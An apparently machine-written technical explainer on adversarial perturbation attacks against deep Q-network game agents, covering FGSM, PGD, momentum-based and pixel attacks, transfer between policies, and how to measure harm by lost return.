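# Adversarial attacks on deep Q-networks and the use of past observations to strengthen them

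## Deep Q-networks and adversarial examples: the background

A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network that controls an agent, such as the player in a video game, by estimating how much future reward each action will bring. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate. An adversarial attack on a DQN deliberately changes the network's input images or sensor readings, usually by a small amount, so that a bad action gets the highest estimate. A standard DQN uses only its current input, which already includes several past images, but both the agent and its attacker may keep much longer records. Whether these records make an attack stronger or easier to carry out depends on how the network learns and what input it receives.

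### States, actions and rewards

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from the consequences of its own actions. At each time step $t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and the environment moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$ and returns a number, the reward $r_t$. In an Atari game, the actions are joystick moves and the reward is the change in score. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. Nobody tells the agent which actions were right, and thousands of steps may pass between an action and its reward, as Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) note in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper that introduced the DQN.

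The agent therefore aims at a sum of rewards, the return. In training this sum is discounted:

$$R_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,t'-t}\, r_{t'}$$

Here $T$ is the step at which the game ends, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a point scored a hundred steps from now is worth about 0.37 of a point scored now. Researchers who measure the damage from an attack often report the undiscounted total, as Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) did in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*.

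Most of the theory assumes the Markov property, meaning that the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. A task with this property is called a Markov decision process. Often, though, the agent gets only an observation, such as one screen image or one set of sensor readings, which leaves out part of the state. The task is then a partially observable Markov decision process. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks and defences, describes this model as closer to real conditions. In such a task, earlier observations can supply information that the current one lacks.

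### Q-values and the Bellman equation

The Q-value $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected discounted return for an agent that takes action $a$ in state $s$ and plays as well as possible from then on. An agent that knew all these values could simply take the action with the largest value in its current state, without planning ahead.

Q-values obey a consistency condition, the Bellman optimality equation:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\!\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a') \;\middle|\; s,a \right]$$

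The value of an action equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state $s'$, averaged over the possible next states. This equation makes learning possible because it relates the value at one step to the value at the next, without requiring the agent to consider the whole future at once. An agent can start with poor estimates and repeatedly replace the left side with the right side. For a small problem, it could store these estimates in a table with one entry per state and action. Mnih and colleagues call that approach totally impractical for their games, because the agent would have to learn each entry separately and could not apply what it learned in one situation to a similar one. A neural network with weights $\theta$ replaces the table and gives estimates $Q(s,a;\theta)$ even for inputs it has never received.

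### How a DQN learns

Training adjusts the weights so that the two sides of the Bellman equation come closer together. For each recorded transition, meaning a state, the action taken, the reward and the next state, the algorithm computes the squared Bellman error:

$$L(\theta) = \left( r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta^-) - Q(s,a;\theta) \right)^2$$

Suppose the network's estimate for moving the paddle up is 0.50, the move brings no reward, and the best estimate in the next state is 0.80. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the target is 0.792, so the error before squaring is 0.292, and gradient descent adjusts the weights slightly to raise the estimate. If the game ends at this step, the target is the reward alone.

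The symbol $\theta^-$ stands for the weights of the target network, a frozen copy of the main network that the algorithm refreshes only at intervals. Without this copy, the target would change with every training step, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains in its account of the 2015 version of the DQN, which learned 49 Atari games.

The algorithm trains on random batches of transitions drawn from the replay memory, a store of the agent's own experience. Mnih and colleagues kept the one million most recent frames and trained on 32 transitions at a time. They give several reasons for not learning from each step as it happens. Reusing a transition in many updates saves data. Training on consecutive frames in order is inefficient because they are so similar, and random sampling breaks up that similarity. Also, an agent whose current policy favors moving left collects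 mostly examples from the left of the screen, which can lock in a bad habit or make the estimates diverge. Sampling experience from many past versions of the policy evens out the training data. According to Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*, disabling the replay memory severely reduced performance.

The agent must also try actions that it does not yet rate highly. During training it picks a random action with some probability and the highest-valued action otherwise. This probability is usually written as epsilon, but so is the size limit on an attacker's change, and from here on epsilon means only the latter. Mnih and colleagues lowered the probability of a random action from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames and trained for ten million in all. They also clipped rewards during training, so that every gain counted as 1 and every loss as −1. Once learning stops, the agent no longer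 needs the replay memory. In the attack experiments of Huang and colleagues, the trained DQN always takes the action with the highest Q-value, so the same input always produces the same action.

### The frame stack

An Atari screen is a colour image of 210 by 160 pixels. The software converts it to grey, then shrinks and crops it to 84 by 84. The network's input is a frame stack of the last four such images, which contains $84 \times 84 \times 4 = 28{,}224$ numbers. In the 2013 design, two convolutional layers, which apply small learned filters across the image, reduce the stack to a set of features. A layer of 256 units then combines them. The last layer has one output per action, between 4 and 18 depending on the game, so a single pass through the network gives all the Q-values. The 2015 version has three convolutional layers and keeps the four-frame input.

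The network receives a stack of four frames because a single frame doesn't show motion. A still image of Pong, a simple table-tennis game, shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving, and the right action depends on the direction. *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs* (2015) likewise notes that no filter can detect velocity in a single frame. Mnih and colleagues formally define the state as the entire sequence of past images and actions, which satisfies the Markov property by construction. The four-frame stack is a practical, fixed-length substitute that captures short-term motion but leaves out everything older.

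Four frames are not always enough either. The 2015 paper on recurrent Q-learning tests this with Flickering Pong, in which each screen has a 50% chance of being blank, so about one stack in sixteen contains no picture. The paper instead uses a recurrent network, which receives one frame at a time and keeps an internal memory between steps. *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning vs Deep Q-Learning* (2019) describes such networks as trickier and slower to train than an ordinary DQN and asks whether they are worth the trouble for simple tasks.

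The agent receives only every $k$-th screen and repeats its last action in between, so the four stacked frames cover more game time than four consecutive screens would. Each new frame replaces the oldest, so every frame is part of the input for four successive decisions. An attacker may be able to exploit this reuse.

### Adversarial examples

Attacks on DQNs exploit a weakness that researchers first described in image classifiers. A classifier may label a photograph of a panda correctly but mislabel an altered copy that looks the same to the human eye. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues named these altered images adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). For an image $x$ and a wrong label $l$, they searched for the smallest perturbation $r$ that makes the network assign $l$ to $x + r$, while keeping all pixel values of $x + r$ between 0 and 1.

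These perturbations are very different from random noise because their effect depends far more on their direction than on their size. On images of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues reduced one network's accuracy to zero with changes of about 0.06 per pixel. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hard for people to read, yet about half of them were still labeled correctly.

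Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained adversarial examples using a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker moves every input by $\epsilon$, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, the output shifts by $\epsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of inputs and $m$ is the average weight size. The shift grows with the number of inputs, even if each input barely changes. For a linear model of a DQN's 28,224 inputs, an $\epsilon$ of 0.001 would shift the output by about 28 times the average weight size. Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they are close enough to linear over short distances for the same reasoning to apply. They used this reasoning to develop a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM).

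The size of a perturbation is usually measured with a norm, and the perturbation limit epsilon is meaningful only if the norm is specified. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, define three common norms, $L_0$, $L_2$ and $L_\infty$. Work on DQNs also uses $L_1$. The table compares two quite different changes to a frame stack with values from 0 to 1.

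| Norm | What it measures | Every value changes by 0.001 | One value goes from black to white |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L_0$ | number of values changed | 28,224 | 1 |
| $L_1$ | sum of all changes | 28.2 | 1 |
| $L_2$ | square root of the sum of squared changes | 0.168 | 1 |
| $L_\infty$ | largest single change | 0.001 | 1 |

The faint change across the whole input is a thousand times smaller than the single bright dot under $L_\infty$, but 28 times larger under $L_1$. Huang and colleagues therefore rescaled their limits when they compared norms. An attacker with an $L_\infty$ limit of 0.001 was allowed a total change of about 28 in the $L_1$ version, enough to turn 28 values fully from black to white, which would be easy to see. Carlini and Wagner caution that no norm perfectly measures what people notice, and this applies especially to games, where a few bright pixels can look like a ball.

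An ordinary digital image stores each pixel in 8 bits, so pixel values change in steps of 1/255, or about 0.004. A perturbation of 0.001 disappears when software saves the altered frame in that format. An attacker using such a small perturbation must therefore add it inside the agent's software, after it converts the pixel values to more precise numbers, rather than draw it on the screen.

### What the attacker knows and can reach

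In a white-box attack, the attacker has the weights of the victim, the agent under attack, and can calculate exactly how each input value affects each Q-value. In a black-box attack, the weights are hidden. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines both terms more narrowly. Its white-box attacker also knows the training data, its black-box attacker knows almost nothing beyond the answers to queries, and everything in between is gray-box. The black-box attackers of Huang and colleagues all have access to the game, and some also know the victim's architecture and training algorithm, so NIST would probably class those as gray-box. Hiding the weights protects the victim less than it may seem, because adversarial examples made for one network often work on another. An attacker can therefore train a surrogate network to stand in for the victim and compute perturbations on that.

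Attacks also differ in when they take place. Most target a trained agent whose weights no longer change. In *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, Behzadan and Munir (2017) instead attacked a DQN while it was still learning Pong, to teach it a policy of the attacker's choosing. Their attacker can change the pixels but not the score, and must change them before the frame reaches the learner. Their game delivered eight frames a second, so the attacker has at most an eighth of a second per frame unless it can also delay the delivery.

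Attacks also differ in how much of the input the attacker can alter. Someone who controls the camera or the screen can change each observation, which has 7,056 values, only once, as it arrives. That change stays in the stack until the frame drops out. To alter the whole stack at every decision, the attacker needs access between the agent's stored frames and its network, and can then perturb the same frame differently each time it is used. Researchers often assume this more powerful position without comment. Behzadan and Munir suggest laser pointers and rearranged objects as physical means of attack, but in their experiment they perturb all four frames of a state, including those already stored, which such physical methods cannot alter.

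### Where past information is stored

Four stores of past information matter for these attacks. The first is the victim's input, which contains the last few frames, so an attacker who can change the whole stack can perturb past frames without storing any. The second is the attacker's own memory of frames from earlier in the episode or from previous episodes, which can be used to prepare or adjust a perturbation. The third is logs of the victim's observations and actions, which an attacker can use to train a surrogate when the victim's weights are hidden. The fourth is the victim's replay memory, which affects its behaviour only through training, so an attacker who gets perturbed observations into it can poison what the network learns.

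## How a small perturbation changes the chosen action

A DQN switches to a different action when that action's Q-value exceeds the current best. To cause this, an attacker needs to know how each input value affects the Q-values. An attacker with access to the weights can find this through backpropagation, which computes the weight updates during training and can also compute the derivative of the network's output with respect to every input. FGSM turns those derivatives into a perturbation in a single step.

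### Deriving FGSM

Let $J(s)$ be a loss that rises as the network's choice gets worse, and let $g$ be the gradient of that loss, the list of its derivatives with respect to the $n$ inputs. For a small perturbation $\eta$, the loss is approximately linear:

$$J(s+\eta) \approx J(s) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \eta_i\, g_i$$

The attacker wants the largest possible sum while changing no input by more than $\epsilon$. Each term involves only one input, so the attacker can maximise the terms separately, by adding $\epsilon$ where the derivative is positive and subtracting $\epsilon$ where it is negative. The perturbation is therefore

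$$\eta = \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(g)$$

and the predicted rise in the loss is $\epsilon \sum_i |g_i|$. Only the sign of each derivative matters here, so an input with almost no influence moves as far as the most influential one. For logistic regression, a linear model with two classes, this perturbation is the worst possible one within the limit. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and with an $\epsilon$ of 0.25 its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%.

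Huang and colleagues also derived versions of the attack for the $L_2$ and $L_1$ norms, with the limits rescaled as described earlier.

| Norm | Limit | Best perturbation under the linear approximation |
|---|---|---|
| $L_\infty$ | $\epsilon$ | $\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(g)$ |
| $L_2$ | $\epsilon\sqrt{n}$ | $\epsilon\sqrt{n}\; g / \lVert g \rVert_2$ |
| $L_1$ | $\epsilon n$ | push the inputs with the largest derivatives to black or white until the budget runs out |

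The $L_2$ version changes each input in proportion to its influence, while the $L_1$ version concentrates the whole perturbation on a few inputs. Under these limits, the $L_2$ attacker can use every perturbation available to the $L_\infty$ attacker, and the $L_1$ attacker can use every perturbation available to the $L_2$ attacker. So at equal $\epsilon$ the $L_1$ attack should do at least as much damage as the others, provided the linear approximation holds for such large changes to single pixels.

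Huang and colleagues explain the success of FGSM by saying that deep networks often learn functions with surprisingly large linear pieces, but this explanation is disputed. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested it by computing exactly where a network passes from one linear piece to the next. Even small perturbations crossed between pieces, and the FGSM direction crossed more pieces than a random direction did. This counts against linearity as the reason adversarial examples exist. FGSM still works because it only needs the gradient at the starting point to be a useful guide, but the result suggests that an attacker could do better by recalculating the gradient along the way.

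### A loss for a network that outputs Q-values

An attack on an image classifier can use the classifier's training loss, which compares its output with the correct label, but a DQN in play has no correct label. Huang and colleagues assume that the victim plays well, so they use its current best action $a^*$ as the label. Their loss is the cross-entropy, which here is the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to $a^*$.

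FGSM is hard to apply to a DQN because the policy is a hard maximum, which gives probability 1 to the action with the highest Q-value and 0 to all the others. If the best action leads by 0.2 and a tiny change to the input cuts the lead to 0.19, the probabilities stay the same. They change only when another action takes the lead, and then they jump. The gradient of the loss is therefore zero for almost every input, so it gives FGSM no direction in which to perturb the input.

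Huang and colleagues get around this by replacing the hard maximum with a softmax, which converts the Q-values into smoothly varying probabilities:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)/T}}{\sum_{b} e^{Q(s,b)/T}}$$

The temperature $T$ controls how strongly the probabilities favour the highest Q-value, and Huang and colleagues set it to 1. They use the softmax only to compute the perturbation, and the victim still takes the action with the highest Q-value.

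Differentiating the loss $J(s) = -\log \pi(a^* \mid s)$ shows what the attack is doing:

$$\nabla_s J = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{a \neq a^*} \pi(a \mid s)\,\big(\nabla_s Q(s,a) - \nabla_s Q(s,a^*)\big)$$

Each bracket is the direction that most quickly closes the gap between the Q-values of the best action and one other action. The attack follows a weighted average of these directions, with more weight on actions with higher Q-values. With only two actions, there is a single bracket, and the temperature has no effect because FGSM keeps only the signs. With more actions, a low temperature puts nearly all the weight on the second-best action, while a high one spreads the weight over all the other actions, whose directions may partly cancel. The same temperature can have different effects in different games because their Q-values do not share a common scale.

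### The action gap and the number of inputs

The following numbers are an illustration and do not come from an experiment. Suppose a DQN playing Pong gives "up" a Q-value of 1.0 and "down" a Q-value of 0.8, so that the action gap is 0.2. Suppose also that the derivatives of these two Q-values differ by 0.01 per input on average, ignoring sign. An attacker who changes one input by 0.001 in the right direction narrows the gap by about 0.00001, which is nothing. Doing the same to all 28,224 inputs of the frame stack moves the gap by

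$$28{,}224 \times 0.001 \times 0.01 \approx 0.28$$

This is more than the gap of 0.2, so "down" comes out ahead and the agent moves the paddle the wrong way.

In general, if the gap is $\Delta$ and the derivatives differ by $m$ on average, the linear approximation predicts that the action changes once

$$\epsilon > \frac{\Delta}{n\,m}$$

In the example, the threshold is about 0.0007. An attacker who can alter only the newest frame controls 7,056 inputs and shifts the gap by just 0.07 at the same $\epsilon$. If the four frames have equal influence, this attacker needs a limit four times as large.

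Random noise is a much weaker attack because its effects on the gap mostly cancel. If the attacker in the example chose each sign by coin toss, and the derivatives all differed by the same amount, the gap would typically move by about 0.0017, 168 times less than under FGSM. Goodfellow and colleagues likewise note that, in classifiers, noise with an average of zero has no effect on a linear output on average. *Attacking and Defending Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Wang, 2022) found that Atari agents withstood random perturbations but almost completely failed under gradient-based ones with the same size limit. Those agents were trained with PPO, an algorithm that learns action probabilities directly, and were not DQNs.

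A network with few inputs can still be vulnerable, because a large average derivative can make up for a small $n$ in the formula. Researchers have also attacked agents whose whole input is a handful of sensor readings.

### Choosing which wrong action to cause

The attack by Huang and colleagues is untargeted, meaning that it pushes the agent away from its best action but doesn't control which action replaces it, so it can do very little harm. Suppose three actions have Q-values of 1.0, 0.95 and 0.1. The agent is most easily pushed into the second action, but if the estimates are right, this lowers its expected return by only 0.05. Forcing the third would lower it by 0.9. A DQN's Q-values rank the actions at every decision, whereas an attacker on a classifier usually has no such ranking of wrong answers.

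Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, target the action with the lowest Q-value, $a_w$. Their attacker minimises $-\log \pi(a_w \mid s)$, which raises the probability of that action. They point out that lowering the probability of the best action, as Huang and colleagues do, won't necessarily have that effect, since the probability can shift to any other action.

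Pattanaik and colleagues' attacker tests several altered inputs before choosing one. After computing the gradient, it tries several step lengths along it and feeds each altered input to the network to see which action it would trigger. It then keeps the input whose action has the lowest Q-value in the true, unaltered state. Pattanaik and colleagues tested this on a double DQN, a variant that corrects the tendency of DQNs to overestimate Q-values. The tasks were balancing a pole on a cart and driving an underpowered car up a hill. Their attack reduced the reward more than Huang and colleagues' attack did.

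It's not clear that the new loss explains the improvement, though. A simpler attack, which tried random perturbations and kept the one leading to the worst action, also beat the method of Huang and colleagues, and it did better than a version that followed the gradient of the new loss without comparing candidates. Checking the candidates against the Q-values may have mattered more than the choice of loss, at least on tasks with so few inputs.

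A targeted attack tries to make the agent take an action the attacker chose in advance, whatever its Q-value. An attacker might use one to make the agent steer towards a particular place. The attacker uses the same cross-entropy loss, with the chosen action in place of $a_w$. Targeted attacks are harder because the chosen action must end up with a higher Q-value than every other action, not only the current best.

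Wang compared untargeted and worst-action attacks on PPO agents in three Atari games, along with a third attack that pushes the altered policy towards actions to which the original policy assigns low probability. All three reduced the scores of agents with ordinary training to almost nothing. Their effects differed mainly on agents that had trained on perturbed inputs, particularly in Space Invaders. If an attacker can change nearly every decision of an undefended agent, the attack's goal may not matter much to the final score.

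### The experiments of Huang and colleagues

Huang and colleagues attacked agents playing the Atari games Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They trained agents with DQN and with two algorithms that learn action probabilities directly, trust region policy optimization (TRPO) and asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C). All the agents had the same network design, so it cannot explain differences between the algorithms.

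For each game and algorithm, five policies were trained from different random starting weights. At most three were kept, and only if they scored within 80% of the maximum over the last ten training iterations. For some combinations, such as A3C on Seaquest, only one policy qualified. The attacker perturbs the input at every step, and each result is the average score over ten episodes.

When the attacker had full access to the weights, an $L_\infty$ attack with an $\epsilon$ of 0.001 cut the score by half or more in many cases. The $L_1$ attacks did the most damage at equal $\epsilon$, as expected from the rescaled limits. In one Pong example, the $L_1$ attack added a false ball below the real one, and the agent missed the real ball and lost the point.

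The DQN agents were the most susceptible, especially to $L_\infty$ attacks on Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. One possible reason is that TRPO and A3C learn policies that sample actions according to their probabilities. If an attack lowers the probability of the right action from 90% to 40%, such an agent still takes it fairly often. A DQN stops taking the right action as soon as another action scores higher. The experiments don't test this explanation, and they cover at most three policies per combination, which is weak evidence for a general ranking. In Space Invaders, however, Qu, Sun and colleagues (2019) found in *Minimalistic Attacks* that when they changed a few pixels at a time, an agent trained with A2C, a close relative of A3C, lost its score faster than a DQN did.

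### Transfer between policies and between algorithms

Huang and colleagues also attacked agents without using their weights. They computed each perturbation on one policy and applied it to another that had learned the same game. In one set of tests, both policies came from the same algorithm and differed only in their random starting weights. In the other, the algorithms also differed. For example, they applied perturbations from a TRPO policy to a DQN.

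It was not obvious that a perturbation made for one agent would also fool another. Two image classifiers usually learn from similar pictures, but a reinforcement learning agent produces its own training data by playing. Two agents with different starting weights may therefore visit different parts of a game and learn to rely on different features of the screen.

The perturbations transferred between policies but lost some strength. Attacks were strongest when computed with the victim's own weights, weaker with another policy from the same algorithm, and weakest with a policy from a different algorithm. Even the weakest significantly reduced the score in most games, particularly at larger values of $\epsilon$. For $L_1$ attacks, changing the algorithm made almost no difference in most cases. This may be because any network that can play Pong would respond to a false ball as it would to a real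 one, while the effect of a faint pattern across the whole image depends more on the details of the network.

These attackers had access to the game and could train a strong agent of their own. The experiments therefore don't show whether someone with only recordings of the victim's play could do the same.

### Perturbations smaller than one grey level

Huang and colleagues note that the inputs they altered with an $\epsilon$ of 0.001 become identical to the originals when converted to 8-bit images. An attacker can therefore use such a small perturbation only from inside the agent's software.

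The result is strong evidence of how sensitive the network is, but weak evidence of what an outsider could do. Someone with access to the software might be able to change the chosen action directly. An attacker working through a normal image file can only change a pixel by 1/255 or more. In the earlier illustration, a change of that size across the whole stack would move the gap by about 1.1, more than five times what is needed.

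Attacks on a few pixels survive conversion to 8 bits. The attack of Qu and colleagues picks positions in the image and sets the pixels there to whole grey levels between 0 and 255. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps and recombines the best candidates, uses up to 400 queries to the network, and no gradients, to search for a perturbation that makes some other action more probable than the original one. Such a perturbation always changes the action of a network that chooses the most probable action, but a large change in the probabilities alone may not.

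In Breakout, changing a single pixel cut the scores of agents from all four algorithms tested, including DQN, by more than half. In Qbert, changing two pixels reduced a DQN's score from 10,000 to zero. The attacker changed pixels only on frames where the network clearly favoured one action. These results don't fit the explanation that many tiny changes add up. In the illustration above, changing one average pixel from black to white would move the gap by only 0.01. For a single pixel to change the action, the network must be far more sensitive to some pixels than to others, or respond to a large change in a way that the linear approximation doesn't capture.

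### Stronger attacks on a single input

FGSM calculates the gradient once and takes one full-sized step. If the network bends along the way, that gradient soon becomes out of date. Iterated attacks take smaller steps and recalculate the gradient after each one. The best known is projected gradient descent (PGD):

$$s^{(k+1)} = \operatorname{Proj}_{\epsilon}\!\left( s^{(k)} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla J(s^{(k)})\big) \right)$$

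Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and the projection pulls back any input value that has moved more than $\epsilon$ from its original. The number $k$ counts the attacker's updates to the perturbation, all made while the game stays at one state. PGD often starts from a random point within the limit, which helps it get away from places where the gradient is misleading.

Momentum is a further refinement. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, introduced it for attacks on image classifiers. The attacker keeps a running total of the gradients and steps in the direction of that total:

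$$v^{(k+1)} = \mu\, v^{(k)} + \frac{\nabla J(s^{(k)})}{\lVert \nabla J(s^{(k)}) \rVert_1}$$

The factor $\mu$ sets how much of the earlier total carries over. Carrying it over smooths out erratic changes of direction and can move the attack past a point where every small step looks worse. Dong and colleagues also found that the resulting images transferred better to other classifiers. *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a later version for reinforcement learning that calculates the gradient at a point slightly ahead in the accumulated direction.

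Every gradient in momentum's running total comes from the same input, so momentum does not use past observations. Dong and colleagues worked with single images, which have no earlier observations. In the Atari attacks described next, the total restarts from zero for each new state. An attacker could in principle carry the total from one frame to the next, which would use past observations, but that would be a different method.

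*ACADIA*, a set of attacks on DQNs published in 2022 by Ali, Al Ameedi and colleagues, combines a random start with repeated steps. iACADIA uses the plain gradient, miACADIA adds momentum, and aiACADIA uses the Adam optimizer, which combines momentum with a step size that adapts to each input. All three take 20 steps of 2/255 within a limit of 8/255, which is about 31 times the smallest limit discussed for Huang and colleagues.

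They compared these with FGSM, PGD, the momentum method of Dong and colleagues (MI-FGSM) and an optimisation-based attack by Carlini and Wagner. The Carlini and Wagner attack looks for the smallest perturbation that produces the desired result, rather than the most harmful one within a fixed limit. Korkmaz (2021, *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies*) writes this problem for a Q-network as minimising $\lVert s_{adv} - s \rVert_p$ on condition that the action with the highest Q-value changes. In the targeted tests of Ali and colleagues, the attacker picked a random target action at each step. The table gives their results for undefended DQNs.

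| Attack | Steps | Time per perturbation, untargeted, Pong | Action changed, Pong | Target action reached, Pong | Target action reached, RoadRunner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 6 ms | 85% | 35% | 43% |
| PGD | 20 | 94 ms | 100% | 100% | 76% |
| MI-FGSM | 20 | 128 ms | 100% | 99% | 96% |
| miACADIA | 20 | 126 ms | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 1,000 | 716 ms | 100% | 100% | 97% |

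In Pong, FGSM changed the action in 85% of attempts, which was enough to make the agent lose 21–0, the worst possible result, so stronger attacks could not lower the score further. Their extra steps helped when the attacker wanted a particular action. In RoadRunner, momentum accounts for most of miACADIA's advantage over PGD, since MI-FGSM succeeded 96% of the time without miACADIA's other parts. The random start mattered more against agents trained to resist attacks. On one such Pong agent, untargeted miACADIA and PGD changed the action 99% of the time, compared with 75% for MI-FGSM.

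Two attacks can change the agent's action equally often but lower its score by different amounts. In BankHeist, both FGSM and a 20-step version of the Carlini and Wagner attack changed the action on every attempt, but the agent scored 0 under FGSM and about 550 under the other attack. This is probably because an attack that minimizes the perturbation tends to stop at the agent's second-ranked action, which is often nearly as good as the best one.

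Ali and colleagues consider their attacks fast enough for real use because they take under 140 milliseconds on an ordinary two-core processor, but whether that is fast enough depends on the task. An Atari console draws 60 screens a second, so an agent that chooses an action on every fourth screen does so about every 67 milliseconds. On that processor, only FGSM and the shortest version of the Carlini and Wagner attack would keep up with a game at normal speed. Faster hardware would help, as would any method that doesn't require the attacker to start again on every frame.

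### What recent work uses as its baseline

Researchers still use FGSM, but mostly as a point of comparison. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes it among its baselines. PGD is now the standard strong attack, often with a limit of 1/255, or one grey level. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses PGD at that limit as the baseline for an agent with discrete actions. Outside games, *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (2026) applies both FGSM and PGD to a double DQN that regulates voltage in a power network.

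In *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025), PGD at this limit reduced the average score of a standard, undefended DQN from 33.9 to 0 in Freeway and from 41,492 to 0 in RoadRunner. An attack that minimises the probability of the best action, the goal Huang and colleagues set in 2017, also reduced both scores to 0. Defeating an ordinary Atari DQN with white-box access and a perturbation at every step is therefore weak evidence that a new attack is better. To show an improvement, the attack has to work with a smaller perturbation, less access, fewer attacked frames or less computing time, or succeed against a defended agent.

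Such results are hard to compare, even when the attacks share a name. Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) say in *RoAd-RL* that most studies use their own code, limits and measures, and they offer a common library for testing DQN and two other algorithms. Its built-in attacks are FGSM, PGD and the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, which changes only the most influential inputs, two at a time by default. Their PGD takes ten steps of $\epsilon/10$, so without a random start an input reaches the limit only if its gradient keeps the same sign throughout. The steps in the 20-step attacks of Ali and colleagues added up to five times the distance to the limit, which left plenty of room to change direction. Both are iterated gradient attacks, but a defence that holds against the shorter one could still fail against the longer.

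## How attacking a Q-network differs from attacking an image classifier

Attacking a DQN on a single input is much like attacking an image classifier, but the two differ over a whole game. A DQN's action changes the game and therefore the images that follow, whereas a classifier's mistake has no effect on the next image. The attacker also has no list of correct actions to check against, and aims to lower the total reward rather than accuracy. The need for speed and the similarity between successive inputs are only differences of degree, because some attacks on speech recognition involve them too.

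### No correct label

An attack on a classifier succeeds if it produces any wrong label. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) point out in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* that a reinforcement learning agent has no correct labels, and that an attack on it succeeds only to the extent that it reduces the agent's reward. Huang and colleagues computed perturbations by using the network's preferred action in place of the label.

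Attacks on image classifiers can also use the network's own choice in this way. *Sequential Attacks on Agents for Long-Term Adversarial Goals* (Tretschk, Oh and Fritz, 2018) describes FGSM for classifiers with the top prediction in place of the label. But someone who attacks a classifier can later compare the result with the true label. A change in a DQN's action shows only that the attack had an effect, and if the original action was a mistake, the attack may even improve the agent's play.

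Qu and colleagues argue from Bellman's principle of optimality that changing an action at any point makes the rest of the game worse than optimal. This holds only if the original action was better than every other action. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features across MDPs* (Korkmaz, 2022) defines a harmful direction by its effect on the return, without assuming in advance that a changed action is harmful. A small shift of the input along a "high-sensitivity direction" greatly reduces the expected return, while a random shift of the same size leaves it almost unchanged.

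### Measuring harm by lost return

The damage from a whole sequence of changed actions has an exact formula. Let $V^\pi(s)$ be the victim's expected discounted return from state $s$ if nobody interferes. Let $Q^\pi(s,a)$ be its expected return if it takes action $a$ once and then plays without interference. If the victim takes actions $a'_0, a'_1, \dots$ under attack, its expected return falls by

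$$V^\pi(s_0) - V^{\text{att}}(s_0) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{att}}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t \Big( V^\pi(s_t) - Q^\pi(s_t, a'_t) \Big)\right]$$

The expectation is over games played under attack, so the states $s_t$ are the ones the agent reaches in those games. Each bracket measures how much the agent would lose by taking $a'_t$, even if the attacker then stopped for good. If the attack leaves a DQN's action unchanged, the bracket for that step is zero.

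The proof is short. By definition, $Q^\pi(s_t,a'_t)$ is the expected value of $r_t + \gamma V^\pi(s_{t+1})$, so each term of the sum equals, on average,

$$\gamma^t V^\pi(s_t) - \gamma^t r_t - \gamma^{t+1} V^\pi(s_{t+1})$$

Adding up these terms cancels every $V^\pi$ except the first, leaving $V^\pi(s_0)$ minus the discounted rewards that the agent collects under attack. This result is known as the performance difference lemma. *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) gives the full argument and cites Kakade and Langford's *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2002) for the result. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) also credits Howard's 1960 work and proves a version for undiscounted episodes of fixed length.

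The proof makes no assumption about how the attacker chose the actions, so the formula also covers attackers that remember earlier frames. However, the formula uses the true values, and the network has only estimates of them. The loss caused by a forced action can also be negative, when that action happens to be better than the one the victim would have chosen.

Suppose an episode lasts 100 steps and there is no discounting. One attacker changes 90 actions, and each change lowers the return by 0.01, for a total of 0.9. Another changes two actions, and each change lowers the return by 1, for a total of 2. The first attack does less than half as much harm as the second, even though its success rate by the usual measure for classifiers is 90% and the second's is only 2%.

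In real games, many mistakes reduce the expected return only slightly. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) reports that, for a trained double DQN playing Seaquest, the average gap between the values of the best and second-best actions was about 0.04, while the average state value was about 15. If those estimates are right, switching to the second-best action once lowers the expected return by less than 0.3%.

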